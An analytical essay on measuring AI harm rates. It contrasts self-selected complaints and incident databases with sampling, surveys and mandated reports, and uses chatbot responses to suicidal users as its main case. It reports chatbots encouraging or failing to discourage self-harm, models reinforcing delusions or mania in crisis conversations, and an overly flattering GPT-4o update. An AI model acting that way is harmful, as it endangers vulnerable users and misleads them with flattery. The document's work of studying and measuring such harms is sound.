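COVID-19 vaccination gave statisticians a rare chance to check very large surveys against an official count. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the CDC's count of American adults who had received a first dose.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
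|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | 14 percentage points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 percentage points |

Both large surveys overestimated vaccination, and their margins of error were far too narrow to include the CDC's figure. The smallest survey's margin of error included it in 10 of 11 rounds. By April the Delphi-Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. The CDC's count also has errors, but even an error of 10%, the largest the researchers allowed for, would not explain a gap of 17 points.

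All three surveys started from random selection. Delphi-Facebook invited a random sample of active Facebook users, and the Census Bureau randomly selected households for which it had a phone number or email address. Axios-Ipsos used a panel recruited by post, and Ipsos provided tablets and internet access to members who had none. The errors in the large surveys came from who could receive an invitation and who chose to answer it. Complaints are probably even less representative, because they don't start from a random sample of users.

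Pollsters usually try to correct such problems by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. Delphi-Facebook weighted its responses by age and gender but not by education. People with no education beyond high school made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of American adults. The Census Bureau did weight by education and race, but its estimate was still 14 points too high. Within each group, people who answered must have differed from those who didn't. Adjusting AI complaints for users' age and education could fail for the same reason.

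The surveys also exaggerated the trend, since their errors had been only a few points in January. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by researchers involved in the Facebook survey, points out that ρ can rise without the sampling getting worse. Suppose vaccinated people are always 1.5 times as likely to respond as unvaccinated people. When 5% of the population is vaccinated, the survey finds 7.3%, and when 50% is vaccinated, it finds 60%. The error grows from about 2 points to 10 even though nobody's willingness to respond has changed. If a harm is rare and the ratio stays constant, the bias nearly cancels out when comparing one year with the next.

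The reply also argues that Meng's measure can't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. Bradley and colleagues did directly test one kind of comparison, ranking the states by vaccination rate. The rank correlation between Delphi-Facebook and the CDC was 0.31 in March and 0.78 in May, so the survey was a poor guide to differences between states in March but a fairly good one in May. Nobody could have known which month's ranking was more accurate without the CDC's figures.

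*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) similarly found that a Facebook-based survey in India with about 25,000 responses was less accurate than a conventional one with about 2,700.

### Which fraud victims complain

Studies of consumer fraud provide some of the best evidence on how complainants differ from other victims. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017, sponsored by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), that included victims who had never complained.

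| Complained to | Share of victims |
|---|---|
| Anyone beyond family and friends | about 45% |
| The seller or manufacturer | 30% |
| A bank, card company or other payment service | about 12% |
| A government body | under 3% |
| A Better Business Bureau | just over 2% |

Victims were at least ten times as likely to complain to the company as to the government. If people harmed by AI behave similarly, developers have far more complete complaint records than regulators do. The FTC doesn't present its complaint data as representative, and Greisman described the data in Senate testimony as self-reported and "not a survey".

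Overall, 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, but the rate was about 20% for debt-relief fraud and less than 1% for fraudulent weight-loss products. Estimating the number of victims from complaints would therefore mean multiplying by about 20 based on the overall rate, but by about 5 for debt-relief fraud and by more than 100 for weight-loss fraud.

Some victims were also more likely than others to complain to anyone. Of those billed for something they never agreed to buy, 61% complained. Fewer than 20% of those who paid for a fraudulent computer repair complained, perhaps because many still believed the repair had been necessary. More educated victims were more likely to complain, while age made no significant difference.

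One of Anderson's results supports using complaints to track trends. The share of victims who complained hardly changed between 2005 and 2017, so the probability of reporting can stay roughly constant for more than a decade. But during those years people had to write their own complaints, without AI to draft them.

### Complaints written with AI

When reporting becomes easier, people report more. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites research on Boston, where reports rose by 33% after the city introduced an app for requesting municipal services. The condition of the streets had presumably not worsened by as much. Chatbots also make complaining easier, because they can turn a few lines of grievance into a formal letter.

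Many people already use language models to write complaints. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analysed 687,241 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator. They estimated the share of the text that a language model had written or substantially changed. Their method wrongly attributed 1.5% of the text to AI before ChatGPT came out. The estimate rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. The researchers caution that growth may appear to have slowed only because AI writing has become harder to recognize.

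AI may also be changing who complains. In 2024 the estimated share of AI-assisted text in complaints settled at 18.2% in highly urban areas and 10.9% elsewhere. It was slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates (19.9%) than in those with more (17.4%). Less educated fraud victims used to complain less, so chatbots might be helping them catch up. However, the study measured only text, so it doesn't show whether people who used AI would otherwise have stayed silent or complained in their own words.

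Complaints to the CFPB more than doubled from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025, according to Berry's *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (2026). A summary by the law firm Orrick (2026) shows that 88% of the 2025 complaints were about credit reports. The CFPB had received just over 150,000 such complaints in 2019. The agency, quoted in PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*, attributes the rise to credit-repair firms that file complaints as part of their business, social-media influencers who encourage their followers to complain, and AI tools that can act on a person's behalf. These causes overlap, so it would be hard to say how much of the rise came from AI alone.

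Counting only successful complaints could remove weak ones, but an increase in that count could still reflect better-written complaints. The three large credit-reporting agencies closed 1.3 million complaints in 2024 by giving the consumer non-monetary relief, such as correcting a record, and 2.1 million in 2025. That rise of about 60% was much smaller than the rise in all complaints. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites research by Sang and Bae, who found that complaints written with ChatGPT's help were more likely to win relief.

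Other public bodies have noticed similar surges. Brennan's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026) reported that Ireland's Data Protection Commission has asked people to "submit something short and to the point". Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or another reputable source blamed AI for a surge in demand. Ten of the cases involved complaints to regulators. In nearly all 84, people used AI to write the text and submitted it themselves. The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the surges, and some of the surges they plotted began well before or after the release of ChatGPT.

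Standard forms might limit the effect of AI on complaints. *The New Pro Se* (2026) looked for signs of AI writing in complaints that people without lawyers filed in American federal courts. The net increase since generative AI arrived was 13.9% for free-form complaints and 4.3% for those on standard forms. But forms contain less prose, so AI's help may be harder to detect there.

When chatbots help people complain about AI products, the effect on the share of complaints that come from harmed users depends on whom they help. In the example of the million users, if chatbots doubled the response rates of harmed and unharmed users alike, the number of complaints would double, but harmed users would still account for 4.8% of them. If chatbots mainly helped people with serious grievances, both the number of complaints and the harmed users' share would rise.

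Outsiders will find it harder to study these changes in future. In August 2026 the CFPB said it would stop publishing the text of complaints because the accounts are one-sided (Berry, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*, 2026).

### Faults that users noticed first

Complaints can reveal a problem even when they can't show how common it is. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude began reporting that its answers had got worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traced the decline to three bugs that the company's evaluations had missed. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third could make the software discard the most probable next word.

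Anthropic measured how many people the first bug affected, which makes it possible to compare the complaints with the actual extent of a fault.

| Group | Share affected by the routing bug |
|---|---|
| Requests to the model Sonnet 4, from 5 August | about 0.8% |
| Requests to Sonnet 4, worst hour on 31 August | 16% |
| Users of the programming tool Claude Code, at least one message | about 30% |
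| Requests to Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud service, at the peak | 0.18% |
| Requests through Google's cloud service | under 0.0004% |

These figures are compatible, even though the highest is tens of thousands of times the lowest. A Claude Code user who complained and a Google customer who saw no problem could both have been right. If each message had a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, independently of the others, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of being affected at least once. But the errors were clustered, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. Some users got a run of bad answers while many others noticed nothing.

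The choice of figure also affects how serious the fault sounds. Anthropic's status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), accurately referred to a "small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests but didn't mention that about 30% of Claude Code users had been affected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) gave the 16% figure and made clear that it applied to the worst hour, but left out the 30% figure.

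Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests started sending many more of them to the wrong servers. The company didn't immediately make the connection, partly because the three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so complaints gave them evidence they couldn't easily have got otherwise. The complaints showed when the problem got worse, but nobody could have used them to work out the 0.8%, the 16% or the 30%.

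Something similar happened in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions to Claude Code and that a senior executive at the chipmaker AMD had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identified three causes:

- In early March, the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster.
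- A bug introduced later that month made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning if a user returned to a session after more than an hour.
- In April, a new instruction to keep answers short reduced the quality of its code.

The first of these was a deliberate trade-off that many users disliked, so not every complaint in the wave described a malfunction. The second was a fault that code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff had not caught. The company found the effect of the third only when it ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. It credited users who had sent feedback through the tool or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. It did not say what share of requests the changes had affected, so readers cannot tell whether the volume of complaints was in proportion to the problem.

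Anthropic said the first reports had been hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. To see why, suppose the company in the example of the million users normally gets about 1,000 complaints a month. Even if users complain independently of one another, chance will move the total up or down by 30 or more in about a third of months. A new fault that harms one user in 100 adds 500 complaints, which would be obvious, but if it harms only one in 1,000, it adds 50, which could easily go unnoticed in the total.

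Someone who reads the complaints can find much rarer faults. Fifty people describing Thai characters in their English answers would stand out among 1,000 complaints about passwords and prices, and even one reproducible example can be enough to find a bug. Once engineers know what to look for, they can check a random sample of conversations to estimate how often it happens.

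## Chatbots and self-harm as a test of direct measurement

An engineer who checks a random sample of conversations doesn't need to know how willing users are to complain. Some researchers therefore want harm rates to come from direct measurement, such as samples of usage logs, population surveys and legally required reports from companies. Investigators would then use complaints and incident databases to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how common it is. Mengesha and colleagues argue for direct measurement of harms too private for anyone to report, and their main example is how chatbots respond to people who talk about suicide or self-harm.

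NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Nobody else knew enough to report those conversations before she died. Such secrecy seems common. A survey summarized by Inflection Weekly (2026) found that about 20% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental-health advice in 2025, and that 63% of them had told nobody.

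### From 12 database entries to 4 million conversations

Mengesha and colleagues asked in how many conversations an American user sought support and a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They compared 2024 with 2025, starting with the relevant entries in the AIID and the OECD's monitor, AIM. The entries multiplied between those years, but many were duplicates or general stories rather than reports of individual cases.

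One of the two AIID entries that had inflated the software's estimate of harms for 2025 was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. AIID had recorded this direct measurement as an incident, and the software apparently counted those users as victims.

The researchers then built a separate estimate from published figures, in three steps:

1. **Users.** ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. The researchers assumed that 18% were American, and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to add the users of other chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly American users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
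2. **Exposure.** OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every chatbot in every week, this gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. **Harm.** From OpenAI's test results, the researchers estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

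Harmful conversations therefore rose by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the harmful share of conversations fell from 60% to 33%. The researchers call this combination of rising exposure and falling harm per exposure "mitigating". Their software gave it a weight of 58.6%, against 9.8% for "escalating" (both rising) and 31.6% for no clear classification.

The last column below shows the growth in each count divided by the threefold growth in exposure. A figure above 1 would mean that chatbots had become more harmful per conversation.

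| Count | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Growth relative to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, all matches | 8 | 77 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| AIID, all matches | 2 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| AIM, individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 | 0.56 |

An analyst who relied on the raw AIM entries would have concluded that chatbots had become three times as harmful per conversation, although the rate fell by almost half in the direct estimate. Cleaning the counts removes the apparent rise, but they are so small that chance could produce almost any trend.

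The counts also measure something different from the estimate. They cover mostly suicides and acts of self-harm, while the estimate of 4 million covers conversations in which a chatbot responded badly, whatever the user did next. Typical responses could have improved while a few very long conversations ended worse than before.

### Why the estimated harm rate fell

OpenAI's 0.15% has no effect on the fall in the harm rate, because it appears in both the harm and the exposure:

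**(users × 0.15% × undesired share) ÷ (users × 0.15%) = undesired share**

A true figure of 0.05% or 0.5% would mean far fewer or far more conversations of both kinds, but the rate would still fall from 60% to 33%. The number of users affects the rate only by giving the busier months at the end of 2025 more weight. The fall therefore depends entirely on OpenAI's figures for how often its own models gave undesired responses.

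Those figures come from tests that OpenAI deliberately made difficult by choosing conversations likely to draw out a bad response. OpenAI warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The tests also count any response that does not fully comply with the company's guidelines as "undesired", so a response that expressed concern but handled the conversation clumsily could fail without encouraging anyone to self-harm. The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably too high, perhaps by a lot.

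The relative fall has better support, at least for its last step. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut undesired responses on suicide and self-harm by 65% in actual use, close to the 60% cut implied by a fall from 20% to 8%. The longer fall, from 60% to 8%, is a cut of 87%, but clinicians who graded 630 responses found that the October model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, the earlier default. If the clinicians' figure applied from August onwards, the average for 2025 would be about 42% instead of 33%.

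Another assumption is that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT did. If they had all kept responding badly 60% of the time, the average for 2025 would be about 44%, still lower than in 2024. But they probably improved too. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations. The newest models did so in 2% to 36%, and almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide.

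Transluce's results support the direction of the trend, but one company's rate can't be applied to every chatbot, because the worst of the newest models reinforced delusions or mania about 18 times as often as the best. Many of the simulated users were difficult cases, so these percentages aren't rates for ordinary use. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, without any safeguards the consumer versions may have had.

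Annual totals also hide changes within 2025. On the researchers' assumptions, harmful conversations rose from about 130,000 in January 2024 to about 650,000 in July 2025, then fell to about 130,000 by December as newer models replaced GPT-4o. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method would show a spike followed by a reversal as a steady change. The increase from 2.4 million to 4 million is correct for the two calendar years, but the recent fall of about 80% would have been more relevant to someone deciding what to do in January 2026.

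The 58.6% is hard to interpret because the software treats errors in harm and exposure as independent. Both are calculated from the same user numbers and the same 0.15%, so an error in either input would mostly cancel out of the harm rate. The simulation therefore overstates the uncertainty from inputs that hardly affect the rate. The more important uncertainty is whether results from OpenAI's hardest tests apply to ordinary conversations on every chatbot, and the software accounts for this only through the rough margin of error the researchers chose. Chatbots probably did respond better per conversation in 2025 than in 2024, but the estimated number of harmful conversations is little more than a guess.

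### Classifiers and rare conversations

The 0.15% figure is a direct measurement, and at 850 million weekly users it amounts to almost 1.3 million people a week. OpenAI uses automated classifiers to find the relevant conversations because there are too many conversations for people to read. The company calls the figure an initial estimate that may "change materially", and says that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the result.

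Suppose that 1,500 of a million users, or 0.15%, discuss suicidal plans. A classifier finds 90% of them, a proportion known as its recall, and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other users. It flags about 2,350 people in all, or 0.235%, and about 1,000 of them are false alarms. An analyst who knows both error rates can work back to the true share:

**true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)**

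With the correct false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the formula gives an estimate of 0.15%. If the analyst believes the false-alarm rate is 0.05%, the estimate rises to 0.21%, and if they believe it is 0.15%, the estimate falls to 0.09%. An error of one user in 2,000 in the false-alarm rate therefore changes the estimate by 40%.

Reviewers can largely solve this problem by reading a few hundred flagged conversations and counting the false alarms. Missed conversations are much harder to count because they are scattered among all the others. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a related weakness in the system that blocks harmful content. When that system fails, the usual reason is that "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". Human review is also an imperfect standard, since the clinicians who graded ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another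 only 71% to 77% of the time.

Improving a classifier can also create a false trend. If recall rises from 60% to 90%, the company will find 50% more cases even if users and models behave as before. OpenAI warns that, for this reason, its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. Reporting drift causes the same problem, but the company can measure the effect of a classifier change by running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations.

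The most detailed study of sampled conversations comes from a much smaller service. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental-health support, to find out how often a user mentioned suicide or self-injury without receiving crisis resources, such as a helpline number.

A language model read every conversation four times and flagged those that might mention suicide or self-injury. Two clinical psychologists read each flagged conversation that Ash's own safety classifier had missed, and a third settled any disagreement. The psychologists found no case in which Ash had failed to offer crisis resources to someone at risk of suicide, but in three conversations, or 0.015% of the total, it had offered none after a mention of self-injury.

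The three failures were 0.38% of the conversations the language model had flagged, which implies it flagged about 790. The 0.38% is fairer to compare with test results than a rate based on all 20,000 conversations, since most of those gave Ash no opportunity to fail. Stamatis and colleagues report that Ash failed on between 0.4% and 11.3% of test prompts about suicide and self-injury, depending on the test, and conclude that failure was far more common in tests than in real use. Compared with the 0.38%, that is true of the hardest tests but not of the easiest. The tests also left out Ash's separate safety classifier and used a different definition of failure. Even so, an analyst who applied the 11.3% to real conversations would have overstated the problem about thirtyfold, and Mengesha and colleagues may have made a similar error with OpenAI's tests.

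The Ash study has weaknesses that a better audit could avoid. Four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI. The conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data, and these users may differ from the rest. The researchers also changed their procedure halfway through. Each conversation was read four times. In the first 10,000 conversations, a flag from any one reading sent the conversation to the psychologists, but in the second 10,000 it took three flags, so the psychologists checked fewer borderline cases.

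The researchers call their failure rate a lower bound because nobody read the roughly 19,200 conversations that the language model never flagged. Reading a small sample wouldn't have helped much. If psychologists had read 500 at random and found no failures, there could still have been up to about 115 among the rest, compared with the three they knew about. The reassuring result on suicide, no failures in 20,000 conversations, is also compatible with a true rate of one in 6,700. At that rate, failures would affect a large number of people using a chatbot the size of ChatGPT.

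### Companies control the logs

Only a chatbot's developer can draw a random sample of its conversations, and the developer also decides what to publish. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* blames deliberate secrecy by large technology companies for much of the ignorance on this subject. The user numbers it quotes aren't directly comparable, since OpenAI reports more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT and Google reports more than 750 million "active" users of Gemini.

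OpenAI has begun to release more data. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), the company said in October that fewer than 2% of teenagers use the chatbot for more than three hours without a break. This is useful for measuring exposure, and no outsider could have produced it. But an average of under 15 minutes a day doesn't show how many teenagers discuss self-harm with ChatGPT or how it responds to them.

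Outsiders can test part of a company's detection system by creating cases themselves. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published the same day as OpenAI's figures, describes more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. Testers used them to explicitly discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests had probably finished before then. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked long enough, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters story. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered an alert.

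The dispute is about alerts, and ChatGPT may have detected some of these conversations without notifying anyone. So if OpenAI published the number of parental alerts, it would be unwise to treat it as a count of teenagers at risk.

Transluce negotiated closer access. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, which it used to make its simulated users more realistic. Transluce has published a dataset based on this information and a template of its legal agreements with the companies. But it never received the conversations, so it couldn't check what the companies' scans had missed.

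### Surveys of use and harm

A survey doesn't need a company's permission, covers every chatbot at once, and can reach people who have never complained. But most of the recent surveys about chatbots and mental health measure use rather than harm, and even their estimates of use vary widely. In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that the reported share of AI users who use it for such support ranged from 3% to 70%. They settled on about 27%, but cautioned that the sources were very different and that researchers had no standard definition of such use.

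Much of the disagreement probably comes from the surveys asking different questions. Mengesha and colleagues cite one survey in which 35% of American adults under 50 said they used AI for mental-health support at least weekly, and another in which 12% of teenagers said they used AI companions for emotional support. Somebody who asks a chatbot how to sleep better before an exam might count in one survey and not in the other. For the same number of harms, using the 3% figure would give a rate about 23 times as high as using the 70% figure.

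Repeating the same survey question gives a more reliable trend. The share of young Americans who sought mental-health advice from chatbots rose from 13% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, which casts doubt on the assumption that 0.15% of users discussed suicidal plans in both years. If the share discussing suicidal plans also rose by half, exposure grew more than fourfold rather than threefold. The estimated harm rate would still fall by about as much, but the number of harmful conversations would have grown by a factor of more than 1.7.

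Surveys can also compare groups that incident databases can't distinguish. Brown University School of Public Health (2025) described a survey of young people in which Black respondents were less likely than others to say that a chatbot's advice had helped. But respondents weren't asked whether they wanted advice about a diagnosed illness, so the survey can't show whether chatbots are advising people who need treatment.

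Asking users about harm directly is harder. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000 each year, a survey of 10,000 users will include about one person harmed that year. Respondents may misremember when the harm happened or not realize that the chatbot's response made it worse. People who have died by suicide can't answer, so researchers would have to interview their families or examine their chat records.

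### What the law requires companies to report

Existing laws that require incident reports weren't designed to measure rates, although mandatory reporting would seem to solve the problem of self-selection. The most general reporting duty is Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or certain other serious incidents. The authorities must then notify the European Commission.

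Lawmakers postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, although Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* lists this duty as in force since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* gives the new dates as December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. There may be few reports before then.

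An ordinary chatbot probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act. Mengesha and colleagues note that companies offering the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The chapter containing that duty has applied since August 2025. However, Mengesha and colleagues consider the definition of a serious incident too narrow because it leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

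The American laws are narrower still. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already applies, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Both apply to only a few leading developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over an AI system. They would probably not cover a teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot.

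None of these laws will produce a public harm rate. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither the American laws nor the European Act requires public disclosure. Article 73 also doesn't require reports to say how many people used the system, so even the authorities will have a count of incidents but no denominator for calculating a rate. Robotaxi companies' crash reports became useful for measuring safety only when combined with the companies' mileage.

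The reports will also depend on what companies know and how they judge it. Under Article 73, a provider must report an incident once it has established that its system caused it or reasonably likely did, but if someone has died, the provider must report even if it only suspects a link. A chatbot company usually doesn't learn of a user's death unless the family, a lawyer or a journalist contacts it, so many of its reports would begin with the same people who supply the voluntary databases.

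The EU could still add a denominator. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that providers of high-risk systems must keep a plan for monitoring them after release, and that the Commission has until September 2027 to issue guidance with a template. If the template required providers to report the number of users or decisions, the authorities could calculate rates.

### A regular sample combined with reports

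The most practical approach is probably to estimate the level of harm from a random sample of conversations every few months and use complaints as early warning between samples. Lazer and colleagues similarly combined Google's fast flu estimates with slower clinical data, which cut the error by more than half.

The sample can be fairly small if reviewers concentrate on the conversations most likely to contain harm. Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a month and a classifier flags 500,000 of them. Reviewers read 2,000 of the flagged conversations and 8,000 of the others, choosing at random within each group. If 100 of the flagged conversations contain a harmful response, the rate in that group is 5%, which means about 25,000 harmful conversations, or 250 per million conversations overall. The margin of error is about 50 per million. In a simple random sample of 10,000 conversations,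 reviewers would probably have found only two or three harmful ones.

Most of the uncertainty comes from conversations the classifier didn't flag. If reviewers find no harm in 8,000 of them, the rate there could still be as high as 375 per million, so the overall rate could be from about 200 to 675 per million. Reviewers could narrow this range by reading more of the conversations that the classifier almost flagged. They could also plant test conversations, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did with its accounts. If the classifier caught 150 of 200 planted cases, its recall would be about 75%, provided the planted cases resembled real ones.

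The company can also use the sample to estimate the reporting probability. If 500 users complained about separate, confirmed cases in the same month, about 2% of harmful conversations led to a complaint. Between samples, the company can use this figure to estimate a provisional harm rate from current complaints.

If complaints double to 1,000 the next month while use stays the same, the provisional estimate doubles to 500 per million. The cause could be a faulty update or a news story that encouraged people to complain. The company could find out which by drawing another sample immediately. If the rate is still 250 per million, the reporting probability has risen to 4%, and the company can use 4% in later estimates.

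Reviewers could also use reports to learn about kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated. They could add each one to their instructions and reread earlier samples to find out whether it is new. Keeping those samples would also let the company rescore them whenever it changed its classifier. Without rescoring, it couldn't separate a change in harm from a change in measurement.

A detailed report can help explain why a rate has changed. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs and records of how a system was built and configured, and make them available to investigators. They give the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI thought the problem might have come from a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial. A sample could show how much more flattering the model had become, but engineers would need a record of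 the changes to find the cause.

An outside auditor should choose the sample of conversations, because the company has an interest in a low rate. To protect privacy, the reviewers could work inside the company's systems and publish only totals. Asking each user for consent would be more respectful, but it would limit the sample to volunteers, and people who discuss suicide may be especially likely to refuse. Regulators would have to decide whether a more accurate rate justifies letting strangers read such conversations without the users' consent.

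Logs end when the user closes the chatbot, so this system would measure harmful responses rather than injuries. Researchers could survey a random sample of the population each year about what happened after their chatbot conversations, and investigators could examine the chat records of people who died.

A large developer could afford this work. At five minutes each, 10,000 conversations take about 830 hours to read, so two full-time reviewers could handle a sample every three months. They would need more time for the conversations that matter most, since many of the suicides that made the news followed thousands of messages.
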